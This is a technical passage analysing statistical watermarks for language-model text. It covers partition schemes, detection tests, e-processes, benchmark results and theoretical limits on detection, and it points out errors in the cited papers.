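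Suppose k = 2 and λ is at least ½, so that only two tokens have any probability. If a of the m tokens have label 1, the two get different labels with probability

$$\frac{2a(m-a)}{m(m-1)}.$$

This is largest at a = m/2, where it equals m/(2(m − 1)). That is slightly more than ½ because, once one of the two tokens has a label, the remaining labels include one more of the other kind.

Tsur and colleagues work through k = 2 for λ of at least ⅓ and state the result for every k and λ, assuming that k divides m. In the general case, the expected distance between a group's probability and 1/k depends only on the group's size. Adding a token to a small group tends to bring its probability closer to 1/k, and adding one to a large group tends to move it further away, so the expected distance is a convex function of size. Because of this convexity and because the sizes must add up to m, the sum of the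 expected distances is smallest when all the sizes are equal. So the best rule is to draw the labels uniformly from all assignments that give every group the same number of tokens.

### What two random groups achieve

For k = 2 and an even m, the worst-case score is

$$R_d^*(\lambda) = \begin{cases} \dfrac34 - \dfrac{m\lambda - 1}{4(m-1)}, & \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1,\\[2ex] \dfrac34 - \dfrac{m-2}{8(m-1)}, & \tfrac13 \le \lambda < \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

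For a large vocabulary, these limits are about ¾ − λ/4 and ⅝. The appendix to Tsur and colleagues' paper gives the first as ¾ − m/4, but the m should be λ.

The two tokens get different labels about half the time, and the smaller group then has probability 1 − λ. Otherwise the smaller group has probability zero, so the average is (1 − λ)/2. Substituting this for p in (1 + p)/2 gives the first limit, ¾ − λ/4. When λ is between ⅓ and ½, there are three tokens, with probabilities λ, λ and 1 − 2λ. All three share a label about a quarter of the time. One of the two likelier tokens is alone half the time, and the least likely token is alone a quarter of the time. The smaller group's average probability is therefore λ/2 + (1 − 2λ)/4, which is ¼ for every λ in this range.

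For k = 2, the first formula gives the exact average score, not only a worst case, if λ is the actual probability of the likeliest token and is at least ½. The group without that token then has the smaller total probability. Each remaining token has the same chance of being in that group, so the group's expected probability depends only on the remaining tokens' total probability, not on how it is spread among them.

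According to *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, which recasts the two-token case as a coding theory problem, more than 90% of the next-token distributions of Llama and Mistral models in routine tasks have λ between ½ and 1. Two random groups give a score of 0.625 at λ = 0.5, 0.575 at λ = 0.7 and only 0.525 at λ = 0.9. A detector therefore has to combine many tokens to reach a useful verdict. He and colleagues derive the limits for a whole text.

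### Independent labels

Drawing each token's label independently, with probability 1/k for each value, is simpler than making the groups equal in size, and almost as good for real vocabularies. Equal-sized groups are like drawing labels without replacement from a deck that holds m/k cards of each kind, while independent labels are like drawing with replacement. Tsur and colleagues swap the terms "with replacement" and "without replacement" in the text before their theorem, but use them correctly in their final calculation.

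Under the worst distribution, at most ⌈1/λ⌉ tokens have any probability, and only their labels count. Removing a few cards from a very large deck hardly changes what remains. Using a bound by Diaconis and Freedman on this kind of sampling, Tsur and colleagues show that the two worst-case scores differ by at most

$$\frac{2k\lceil 1/\lambda\rceil}{m}.$$

With k = 2, λ = ½ and 100,000 tokens, the bound is 0.00008. The actual difference is smaller still, at about 0.000001.

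The choice between equal-sized groups and independent labels has a visible effect in a tiny vocabulary. In an experiment with ten equally likely tokens and one secret bit, Tsur and colleagues measured a detection probability of 0.75 with equal-sized groups and about 0.7 with independent labels. The 0.75 equals the ceiling and matches the optimum found by the exact solver. The lower figure follows from the binomial distribution. Ten coin flips put an average of 3.77 tokens in the smaller group, which gives a detection probability of (1 + 0.377)/2, or 0.688. Even in this vocabulary, the advantage of equal-sized groups nearly disappears if two tokens have probability ½ each and the rest have none. The detection probability is then 0.639 with equal-sized groups and 0.625 with independent labels.

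### More than two secret values

The ceiling of 1 − 1/(2k) rises from 0.75 at k = 2 to 0.9 at k = 5 and 0.95 at k = 10. Tsur and colleagues found that detection improved with k for uniform distributions over 10 and 60 tokens, with diminishing gains. It dropped when k didn't divide the number of tokens, because the groups could not be equal. With ten tokens and groups as equal as possible, the formula gives 0.9 for k = 5 but 0.85 for k = 6.

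They also describe the worst-case score as rising with k, but their own formula contradicts this for some values of λ. For λ of at least ½ and a large vocabulary, it simplifies to

$$R_d^*(\lambda) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\min\Big(1-\lambda,\ \frac1k\Big).$$

| k | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
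| 10 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Increasing k makes the two tokens less likely to share a label and accidental matches rarer. But the two tokens can match at most two of the k possible values of the secret S. When S takes any other value, a match is impossible and the token carries no evidence for the match test. Increasing k therefore raises the average evidence per token until k is about 1/(1 − λ), and lowers it after that.

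The second effect depends on the remaining probability being concentrated on a single token. If one token has probability 0.5 and thousands of others share the rest equally, every group contains some of them, and the score at k = 10 is about 0.725 instead of 0.545. So the best k depends on how a model typically spreads probability among the tokens other than its first choice, which λ does not measure.

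Tsur and colleagues also simulated sequences of tokens with λ = 0.8 and k from 2 to 5, placing the remaining 0.2 of the probability either on one token or evenly across the rest of a 20-token vocabulary. In both cases detection improved as k increased, with the largest gains at small k. This agrees with the table, where the λ = 0.8 column peaks at k = 5.

### Equal size or equal probability

Groups of equal size rarely have equal probability. When one token has probability 0.9, random labels put about half of the remaining 0.1 in the same group as that token, where it doesn't help the detector. A designer who knew Q could put the likeliest token in one group and the rest in the other. For λ of at least ½, this would raise the score from ¾ − λ/4 to 1 − λ/2, which doubles the advantage over guessing.

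Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, go part of the way. SSG stands for "Sort-then-Split by Groups". At each step the method sorts the tokens by their logits and pairs neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. A keyed coin flip for each pair makes one of its tokens green and the other red. If $p_1$ is the probability of the likeliest token, the green group's probability $p_g$ always satisfies

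$$\frac{1-p_1}{2} \le p_g \le \frac{1+p_1}{2}.$$

To see why, suppose green gets the less likely token of every pair. The second token is at least as likely as the third, the fourth at least as likely as the fifth, and so on, so green has at least as much probability as red does without the first token. Those two amounts sum to $1 - p_1$, so green has at least half of it. Independent random labels don't guarantee this. If n tokens hold nearly all the probability, they all land in one group with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is ½ for two tokens and ¼ for three.

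*WaterMod*, by Park, Park and colleagues (2025), is a similar method that ranks tokens by probability and puts the odd-ranked ones in one group and the even-ranked ones in the other. This is the most uneven division SSG can produce, because the odd-ranked group gets the likelier token of every pair.

Both methods add a constant to the logits of green tokens, as the red-green watermark does, and so distort Q. The correlated channel could also use their partitions, without the distortion. Using them on the four drinks, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the correlated channel would score as follows.

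| How the drinks are divided | Smaller group, on average | $R_d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Random groups of equal size | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| Alternate ranks, as in *WaterMod* | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| Random split of each pair, as in SSG | 0.40 | 0.700 |
| "Tea" against the rest | 0.50 | 0.750 |

Most of SSG's benefit comes from separating the two most likely tokens. Gu and colleagues tried balancing only the top 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens and splitting the others at random. Balancing the top two alone brought a substantial improvement, and balancing more tokens added little and slowed generation.

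### What the detector must then know

A detector can recompute random labels from the key and the preceding tokens. To rebuild SSG's groups, it must also sort the vocabulary as the generator did, which means running the model again at every position, ideally with the original prompt. *WaterMod* has the same requirement. Both methods therefore lose the main practical advantage of random labels, that anyone with the key can test a text without access to the model.

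Gu and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters. With a green-token bonus of δ = 2, they generated programs for two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They replaced the missing prompt with a generic instruction, such as a request to write a Python function. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts that a plain count of green tokens detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

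| Model and task | Random groups | SSG with prompt | SSG without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 22.0 | 39.0 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | 37.8 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HumanEval | 13.4 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 41.7 | 90.9 | 81.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GSM8K | 63.6 | 89.4 | 71.2 |

With the prompt, SSG helped in every row, though barely for LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval. Without the prompt, most of the gain remained on MBPP and for DeepSeekMath-7B, but on HumanEval it disappeared or became a loss.

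A detector that runs the model can also use the model's probabilities in other ways, so a plain count with random groups is not the only fair baseline. EWD, an existing detection method, gives more weight to tokens at positions where the model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval with the prompt, EWD raised detection with random groups from 22.0% to 32.9%, and adding SSG raised it to 50.6%. Without the prompt, EWD detected 43.3% with random groups and 28.0% with SSG. A wrong prompt can give SSG the wrong groups, which is a more serious error than the poor weights it gives EWD.

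When the detector reconstructs a pair wrongly, it flips a different keyed coin, which is right only half the time. This weakens the watermark's signal but does not cause false alarms, since any token in a text written without the key is green with probability ½. *WaterMod* lacks this protection because its coin is not fair. To preserve fluency, it almost always makes the most likely token's group green when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A predictable text will therefore contain mostly green tokens even without a watermark, but Park and colleagues assume in their test that half of its tokens are green.

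*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) makes the groups exactly equally likely by splitting tokens between them. It lays the tokens end to end on a line of length 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and cuts the line into equal bins. The secret selects a bin, and the sampler picks a random point in it and writes the token at that point. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 and there are two bins, it fills the first bin and four-fifths of the second. The sampler then writes that token with probability 1 for one secret bit and 0.8 for the other. The correlated channel does the same when the token is alone in its group. More generally, two equal bins give Bob the same score as putting the divided token entirely in the bin that holds more of it, so exact balance adds nothing to the one-token test with one secret bit.

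The detector for *QuantileMark* must also reconstruct the model's distribution. Zhu and colleagues accept this requirement because they want to embed user identifiers, which only the provider could link to real people anyway.

A partition can instead be balanced only on average, so that the detector doesn't have to run the model. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) describes a fixed table that assigns each token to one of four bands. The table was learned from the output of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which can fill in tokens in any order. On new text, each band had 24–26% of the probability on average, whereas a fixed hash of the tokens put 36% in one band. The table helped much less at individual positions. Among positions where the most likely token had probability below 0.98, a single band held more than 90% of the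 probability in 27% of cases, compared with 30% for a keyed hash. Some of these cases are unavoidable, because a token with probability above 0.9 puts its band above 90% under any table.

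## Recovering the bits and testing a whole text

When the labels are random, a detector needs only the text, the secret key and the model's tokenizer. It splits the text into tokens and, at each position, hashes the key with the window, which is the h tokens just before that position. The hash seeds a pseudorandom number generator, which reproduces the side information S and the partition bits B that the sampler used there.

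Suppose h = 2 and a text contains "She poured a cup of tea". To test "tea", the detector hashes the key with "cup" and "of". If this gives s = 0 and "tea" has label 0, the position is a match. Earlier words don't affect the result. The prompt matters only for the first h tokens of a response, because their windows include prompt tokens. A detector without the prompt has to skip those tokens.

Detection takes less computation with independent labels than with equal-sized groups. Each label can come from a separate hash of the key, the window and the token, so the detector computes only the one it needs. With equal-sized groups, it usually has to repeat the shuffle of the whole vocabulary at every position.

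### How many tokens to hash

The secret could instead depend on a token's position in the text, but then deleting one word would pair every later token with the wrong secret. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe deriving the secret from the window of preceding tokens as the common solution, because the detector recovers the correct secrets once the edit is outside the window. Kuditipudi and colleagues keep a fixed sequence of secrets and search for the alignment that fits the text best, which takes time proportional to the length of that sequence.

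A long window makes each edit more damaging, because changing one token spoils its own position and the h positions after it. If an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, the share of positions where the token and its whole window survive is 0.9^(h+1), or 81% for h = 1, 59% for h = 4 and 39% for h = 8. But a short window recurs more often, and with h = 0, every position in every text uses the same bits.

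*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) uses h = 4 for SynthID-Text, the watermark Google applies to its Gemini chatbot. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), repeats are rare once h is at least 3. Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe an adaptive scheme that lengthens the window until its tokens contain enough entropy to make a repeat very unlikely.

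### Repeated windows during generation

A repeated window produces the same secret bit and labels, so the watermark is no longer distortion-free for the whole response. *TextSeal* and *BiMark* avoid this by turning off the watermark at repeated windows, which is called repeated-context masking. This masking requires the sampler to keep a list of the windows it has used.

The list can cover one response or several. Dathathri and colleagues prove that a list covering K responses makes the watermark distortion-free over K responses taken together. They use K = 1 in most experiments, which preserves the distribution of each response but makes different answers to the same prompt more alike. A larger K restores some of that variety but weakens detection. With an unlimited list, common windows would be used up one after another and the watermark would eventually vanish, as Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev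 (2026) point out in *AutoMark*. A larger K also makes it harder to test a single text, because the detector has no record of which windows earlier responses used and so has to score some positions that carry no watermark.

Masking also weakens the watermark in repetitive text, because fewer positions carry it. *Signature filtering* (2026) reports tests of masking with the red-green watermark on OPT-1.3B. On ordinary web text with a small green-token bonus of δ = 0.5, masking raised the detection rate from 6.1% to 7.5%, but with larger bonuses it made no difference or slightly hurt detection. On two sets of programming problems, it lowered detection at every strength tested. *WeaveMark* (2026) describes a dilemma for watermarks that skip repeated windows, in which a larger h leaves more positions to mark but makes scattered edits much more damaging.

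### Repeated windows during detection

Repetition also causes false alarms, as with the author who keeps writing "Barack Obama", because the test counts a single coin flip many times.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, using ten keys, for a million tests per setting. Earlier studies had checked false positives on only about 500 texts. The usual z-test produced many more false positives than its theory predicted, and the excess was greatest for short windows. They estimate that h would have to be much larger than 8 for reliable results. One passage, about a genus of thrips, ended in a long run of formatting tokens. The red-green test with h = 2 gave it a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which is the test's estimate of the probability that unwatermarked text would score so high.

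Two changes solved the problem for every h except 0, where a slight excess remained. The first replaced the normal approximation behind the z-test with the exact binomial distribution. The second scored each combination of window and following token only once. Fernandez and colleagues also tried scoring each window only once, whatever token followed it, but this discarded more data and detected fewer watermarked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that skipping repeats can even make a detector more sensitive, since a repeated phrase is usually predictable and provides little evidence.

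For the correlated channel, the better rule depends on how the sampler works. With independent random labels, two different tokens after the same window match S independently, so a detector can safely score both. With a fixed partition, the two tokens might share a label, in which case they would both match or both fail. If the sampler masks repeated windows, the second token carries no watermark, so scoring each window once loses no evidence.

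### Counting matches

Suppose n positions remain after the detector has removed repeats, and M of them match. In text written without the key, each matches with probability 1/k, so M follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success rate 1/k. The p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least M. For a quick approximation, Tsur and colleagues use the z-score, which measures the excess of matches in standard deviations:

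$$z = \frac{M - n/k}{\sqrt{n\,\frac1k\left(1-\frac1k\right)}}.$$

With k = 2, 65 matches in 100 positions give z = 3. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.0013, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.0018. The error grows with k because the distribution becomes lopsided. With k = 10, chance produces an average of 10 matches in 100 positions, and 19 matches also give z = 3, but the exact p-value is 0.0046. A detector that needs a reliable false-positive rate should therefore use the binomial distribution.

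Tsur and colleagues also call the red-green statistic, which counts tokens labelled 1, a valid test for their watermark. It controls false alarms, but it has no power when S is a separate fair bit. In that case the emitted tokens are independent of the labels alone, so the detector has to compare the labels with S.

### How many tokens a verdict takes

A z-score of 3.09 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With k = 2 and an average match rate of μ, the expected z after n tokens is (2μ − 1)√n. For λ of at least ½ and a large vocabulary, the worst-case match rate is 1 − λ/2, so the expected z is (1 − λ)√n. It reaches 3.09 when

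$$n = \left(\frac{3.09}{1-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

At λ = 0.5 the match rate is 0.75 and n is about 38. At λ = 0.9 the match rate is 0.55 and n is about 955. Halving the amount by which the match rate exceeds 0.5 quadruples the length of text required.

At these lengths, the average watermarked text scores at the threshold, so the detector would miss about half of such texts. Catching 95% of them takes about 82 tokens at λ = 0.5 and 2,230 at λ = 0.9.

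A larger k changes these numbers much more than the one-token scores suggest. For the same worst case, the expected z is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{k-1}\,\min\left(1-\lambda,\ \frac1k\right),$$

which gives the following text lengths for an expected z of 3.09.

| k | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 239 | 955 |
| 3 | 43 | 119 | 477 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 239 |
| 10 | 106 | 106 | 106 |

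At λ = 0.9, increasing k from 2 to 10 raises the worst-case one-token score only from 0.525 to 0.545, but it cuts the length of text required to a ninth. The one-token score depends only on the gap between the match rates of watermarked and ordinary text. Over many tokens, the random variation in ordinary text also matters, and it shrinks as accidental matches become rarer. The figures for k = 10 are rougher than the others because the distribution is lopsided.

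Real text mixes open choices with forced ones. If half the positions have λ = 0.5 and the model is certain at the rest, the average excess of matches is halved and the detector needs about 153 tokens. The plain count gives every position equal weight, so the forced positions dilute the evidence. A detector that could identify the open positions and count only those would need 38 of them, or about 76 tokens in all.

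For n tokens drawn independently from the same Q, Tsur and colleagues bound the score of the best possible detector, one that knows Q. Let p be the probability of the smaller group, the same at every position. With equal weight on false alarms and misses, their bounds are equivalent to

$$1-\tfrac12\rho^{\,n}\ \le\ R_d\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-\rho^{\,2n}}\right), \qquad \rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(p+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2}}\left(1+\sqrt{1-2p}\right)\right).$$

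The number ρ measures the overlap between watermarked and ordinary tokens, and it equals 1 when they are indistinguishable. For two equally likely groups, ρ is 0.707, and ten tokens give a score between 0.984 and 0.9998. When p = 0.1, ρ is 0.969, and the score is between 0.63 and 0.84 for ten tokens and between 0.978 and 0.9995 for a hundred. The error falls exponentially with length, which is why Tsur and colleagues consider small gains on a single token worth pursuing. However, the bounds apply to an idealized source, while in language Q changes at every step, and so does p when the labels are random.

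### False alarms under one fixed key

The binomial calculation averages over all the keys a provider could choose, but a provider usually picks one and keeps it. That key fixes whether each common phrase matches. If the most common English phrases happen to match, ordinary English texts all start with more matches than the calculation predicts.

Gloaguen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad watermark. Its key divides the vocabulary into a hundred classes, and its detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, the false-positive rate is 1%. But a provider whose key puts the full stop in the first class would flag most human writing. They therefore also require that, for any given population of texts, at most a small share β of keys have a false-positive rate above the advertised level α. The configurations of Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text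 that they tested failed this requirement.

Any test that is valid on average over keys can meet this requirement by dividing its p-values by β. The test then flags a text only if the original p-value is at most αβ, so its false-positive rate averaged over keys is at most αβ. At most a share β of keys can therefore have a rate above α, because otherwise the average would exceed αβ. For β = 5%, the threshold for the original p-value falls from 0.001 to 0.00005, and the required z rises from 3.09 to 3.89. The token counts calculated above rise from 38 to about 61 and from 955 to about 1,510. Gloaguen and colleagues found the correction conservative.

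### Tests that can stop at any time

The match test assumes that the detector fixes the amount of text in advance. A platform that monitors text as it arrives might instead test after every token and stop as soon as z passes 3.09. This inflates the false-positive rate, because each test is another chance for a false alarm, and with unlimited text a false alarm would eventually be certain.

Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, solve this with a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1 and can't go below zero, and in unwatermarked text its expected value is at most 1, no matter what rule decides when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α in such text is at most α. A detector can therefore check the score after every token and stop when it reaches 1,000, with a false-positive rate of at most 1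 in 1,000.

In a simple version for match counts with k = 2, the detector bets a fraction b of its fortune on a match at each new position. A match multiplies the fortune by 1 + b, and a mismatch by 1 − b. Matches and mismatches are equally likely in ordinary text, so the average factor is 1. In watermarked text with match rate μ, the fortune grows fastest when b = 2μ − 1. At μ = 0.75, the detector bets half its fortune each time and typically reaches 1,000 after about 53 tokens. At μ = 0.55, it bets a tenth and takes about 1,380 tokens. The fixed-length test needs 38 and 955 tokens respectively, so being able to stop at any time requires roughly 40% more text.

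μ isn't known in advance, so the detector has to learn how much to bet. Su and colleagues developed their methods for Gumbel-max, where the evidence from each token is its secret number U. One method uses a fixed betting formula and sets each bet to the size that would have worked best on earlier tokens. Another estimates the whole formula from earlier tokens. They recommend averaging the two fortunes. The average is also an e-process, and in the long run it grows as fast as the better of the two.

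In simulations and on text from OPT-1.3B, only the e-processes kept the false-positive rate at its stated level under continuous monitoring, while the rates of the fixed-length tests rose quickly. When the length was fixed, some of those tests caught more watermarked texts than the e-processes did, especially Aaronson's original sum of −log(1 − U). The averaged e-process caught nearly as many, and at a temperature of 0.5 it sometimes caught more than any of them. Low temperatures make many tokens nearly certain, and in long texts these tokens add noise to a sum. An e-process stops once it reaches its threshold, so later tokens don't affect it.

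The adaptive bets must be recomputed from all earlier evidence. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (Luo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for Gumbel-max with a fixed bet whose fortune depends only on the number of tokens and a running total. The fixed bet on matches has the same advantage, because the fortune after M matches in n positions is $(1+b)^M(1-b)^{n-M}$.

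Repeated windows are a problem here too, because a second bet on the same phrase is no longer fair. The detector must therefore skip repeats as it goes.

### Simulated texts

Tsur and colleagues first tested their watermark on artificial sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 20, with k = 2 and groups of equal size. They compared it with the red-green watermark at several values of δ by plotting the share of watermarked texts detected against the false-positive rate. With λ = 0.5, the correlated channel did better than red-green at every δ they tried. With λ = 0.8, red-green did better at the higher values of δ, but distorted Q.

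The two-token worst case explains both results. When both tokens have the same label, neither watermark has any effect. When the labels differ and each token has probability ½, the correlated channel matches every time, while red-green picks the green token with probability 0.73 at δ = 1 and 0.95 at δ = 3, and cannot reach 1 at any finite δ. When the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the correlated channel can match at most 70% of the time without distorting Q. Red-green picks the green token 66% of the time on average at δ = 1 and 91% at δ = 3, overtaking the correlated channel at about δ = 1.25.

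### Real text from WaterBench

Tsur and colleagues ran actual language models on six of the nine tasks in *WaterBench* (2023), a benchmark for watermarks. Each cell below gives the z-score, then the benchmark's quality score for the task. Higher is better for both.

| Task | Quality without watermark | Correlated channel, k = 2 | Correlated channel, k = 3 | Red-green, δ = 1 | Red-green, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
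| Knowledge understanding | 32.76 | 0.64 / 31.00 | 0.05 / 33.20 | 1.38 / 30.00 | 1.51 / 26.58 |
| Knowledge memorization | 5.84 | 0.66 / 5.21 | 0.58 / 5.85 | 0.64 / 5.60 | 1.46 / 4.72 |
| Finance questions | 21.35 | 2.48 / 21.32 | 2.95 / 21.16 | 1.58 / 21.51 | 4.33 / 21.10 |
| Long-form questions | 21.88 | 3.39 / 21.17 | 4.20 / 21.76 | 2.58 / 21.32 | 5.87 / 21.04 |
| News summaries | 26.18 | 1.63 / 25.86 | 2.20 / 26.07 | 1.40 / 26.45 | 3.37 / 25.38 |
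| Code completion | 51.51 | 1.72 / 46.11 | 0.72 / 46.44 | 1.09 / 47.03 | 2.55 / 40.68 |

Tsur and colleagues report lower z-scores for the correlated channel with k = 3 than for red-green with δ = 1 on knowledge understanding, knowledge memorization and code completion, although they write that the channel matches or exceeds red-green on all tasks. With k = 2, the correlated channel has a higher z-score than red-green with δ = 1 on every task except knowledge understanding. Red-green with δ = 3 has the highest z-score on all six tasks.

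They also call the z-scores for k = 2, which range from about 0.6 to 3.4, statistically significant. But a z-score of 0.64 corresponds to a p-value of 0.26, so about a quarter of unwatermarked texts would score at least as high. Only finance questions, long-form questions and code completion pass at the lenient 5% level, which requires a z-score of at least 1.645, and only long-form questions pass at the 1 in 1,000 level.

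Short answers probably account for the lowest scores. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025), which also follows WaterBench, limits answers on its concept-probing task to 16 tokens. With k = 2 and a match rate of 0.58, the expected z for 16 tokens is only 0.64.

Strong distortion did lower the quality scores. Red-green with δ = 3 lost about 6 points on knowledge understanding and 11 on code completion. Tsur and colleagues highlight a 6.6-point advantage for the correlated channel on knowledge understanding, but that compares red-green at δ = 3 with the correlated channel at k = 3, where z was 0.05 and the watermark was effectively undetectable. Compared with red-green at δ = 1, the correlated channel scored better on three tasks and worse on three at k = 3, and worse on five at k = 2. On code completion, the correlated channel at k = 2 also scored more than 5 points below unwatermarked text,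 which is surprising for a distortion-free method. Repeated windows in code or chance could explain the drop, but the published results include no error bars that would help to decide.

*WaterBench* recommends adjusting all watermarks to the same strength before comparing quality. Tsur and colleagues did not do this, so a better quality score in their table may only mean that the watermark was weaker. Later tests in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* found the correlated-channel watermark weaker than both of that paper's new watermarks.

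Their remaining measure is perplexity, which is meant to show how natural a text is. It is the exponential of the tokens' average negative log-probability, so a lower value means the text was more predictable. Tsur and colleagues report values between 0.10 and 0.40, but perplexity can't be less than 1 under their formula, so the figures may be logarithms of perplexity.

A more serious problem is that they take the probabilities from the watermarked distribution, after the secret has favoured some tokens, and not from Q. A watermark therefore gets a better score for narrowing the choice. In the four-drinks example with a match rate of 0.95, the perplexity is 3.1 under Q but 1.9 under the watermarked distributions, even though each drink appears exactly as often as before. Gumbel-max would have a perplexity of 1, the best possible, on any text, because the secret fully determines its choice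 of each token.

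## What no watermark can beat over a whole text

In the worst case for λ = 0.9, a match test with two groups needs about 2,230 tokens to catch 95% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Another watermark or detector might need far fewer. He and colleagues work out how well the best possible combination of watermark and detector could do. They treat a complete text x as a single draw from the model, with probability Q(x), and minimize the share of watermarked texts that the detector misses. They require the false-positive rate to be at most α for every possible distribution of human text, and the distribution of watermarked text to differ from Q by at most ε.

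### The floor on missed detections

Human text could come from an author who always writes the same thing, so the first condition must hold for each text separately. For any text x, the detector may flag x for at most a fraction α of the secret's possible values.

This limits what the detector can catch. The probability that the watermarked model writes x and the detector flags it cannot exceed Q(x), if the watermark is distortion-free, because the model writes x no more often than that. It also cannot exceed α, because the detector flags x for at most that share of secrets. Adding up over all texts gives

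$$\Pr(\text{missed}) \;\ge\; 1-\sum_x \min\big(Q(x),\alpha\big) \;=\; \sum_x \big(Q(x)-\alpha\big)_+,$$

where the subscript + means that negative terms count as zero.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time and otherwise writes one of many longer answers, each with probability below 0.01. If α = 0.01, the detector can flag "Yes" for only 1% of secrets, since a person might have written it. At least 39% of the model's answers therefore go undetected under any distortion-free watermark. If the model always answered "Yes", at least 99% would go undetected.

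The floor falls quickly as texts get longer. If no token has probability above λ, no text of n tokens has probability above λⁿ, and the floor is zero once λⁿ is at most α. With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, this happens at 66 tokens. A watermark that carries one of M messages has the same floor with α/M in place of α. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) shows how to reach it.

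Distortion lowers the floor by moving probability away from texts that have more than α. If ε limits the total variation distance from Q, the floor becomes

$$E-\min(\varepsilon,\,E,\,R),\qquad E=\sum_x\big(Q(x)-\alpha\big)_+,\quad R=\sum_x\big(\alpha-Q(x)\big)_+.$$

E is the surplus above α, and R is the room below α on all other texts. In the "Yes" example, a distortion of 0.1 lets the model say "Yes" only 30% of the time, which lowers the floor from 0.39 to 0.29. Room rarely limits detection for real text, but it can when there are few possible answers. If the only possible texts were the four drinks and α were 0.2, the detector could catch at most 4 × 0.2 = 80% of answers, however much the watermark distorted them.

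### How this criterion differs from the one-token score

The detection probability $R_d$ of Tsur and colleagues weights false alarms and misses equally. For the four drinks with the labels of the worked example, $R_d$ is 0.725, because the match test flags 95% of watermarked answers and 50% of ordinary ones, too many false alarms for any provider to use the test on its own. At α = 0.01, no detector can catch more than 4% of these one-word answers, since each of the four drinks contributes at most 0.01.

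The criteria also define the worst case differently. Tsur et al. look for the least favourable Q that λ allows and assume that unwatermarked tokens also come from Q. He et al. compute the floor for the model's actual Q but make no assumption about human authors.

On a single token the correlated channel comes close to the floor if we set α = 1/k, the false-positive rate of the match test. The share that the test misses is

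$$\mathrm{TV}(P_Y,P_S)=\sum_j\Big(p_j-\frac1k\Big)_+,$$

which is the floor with groups in place of texts. In the worked example this is 0.05, while the floor at α = ½ is zero. The difference comes from putting "tea" and "milk" in the same group, which then has probability 0.55.

The loss is much greater over many tokens. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, and α = 0.001, the floor drops below 5% at 39 tokens, while the match test needs 2,230 tokens to get below 5%. With two equally likely tokens and the same α, the floor reaches zero at 10 tokens, and the match test needs 82 to catch 95%. A match count reduces each token to one bit and keeps only the total, whereas a detector that reaches the floor checks the exact text.

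### Fixed and designed secrets

The side information has so far had a fixed distribution, such as that of a fair bit. A designer could also tailor the distribution to the model. He and colleagues prove that doing so doesn't lower the floor, though it does simplify the detector.

The first case uses a fixed continuous secret, a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the four drinks counts as a complete text, and α = ¼. The construction gives each drink an interval whose length is its probability or α, whichever is smaller.

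| Drink | Probability | Detector flags it if u is between | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.05 |
| water | 0.15 | 0.50 and 0.65 | 0 |
| milk | 0.05 | 0.65 and 0.70 | 0 |

When u is below 0.70, the sampler writes the drink whose interval contains u. When u is above 0.70, it writes "tea" with probability 5/6 and "coffee" with probability 1/6, which restores the original probabilities. The detector flags nothing in this second case, so it misses 30% of the answers, which is exactly the floor. It flags any given human answer with probability at most ¼. But it needs the intervals, which depend on Q.

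A fixed discrete secret works only if the probabilities of its values fit those of the words. "Coffee" needs its own secret values, with a total probability between 0.25 and 0.30. If the secret has four equally likely values, one of them is enough, because it has probability 0.25. With five, one value has too little probability (0.2) and two have too much (0.4). Ten values work if the detector can randomize. Three of them belong to "coffee", and when one of those values occurs, the detector flags the word with probability 5/6, so the false-positive rate is 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.25.

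A designed secret can be the name of a drink. It is "tea" with probability 0.25, "coffee" with 0.25, "water" with 0.15, "milk" with 0.05, and blank with 0.30. The sampler writes the named drink, or draws from the leftover probabilities if the secret is blank. The detector flags the text if it equals the secret. This detection rule is the same for every model and also reaches the floor.

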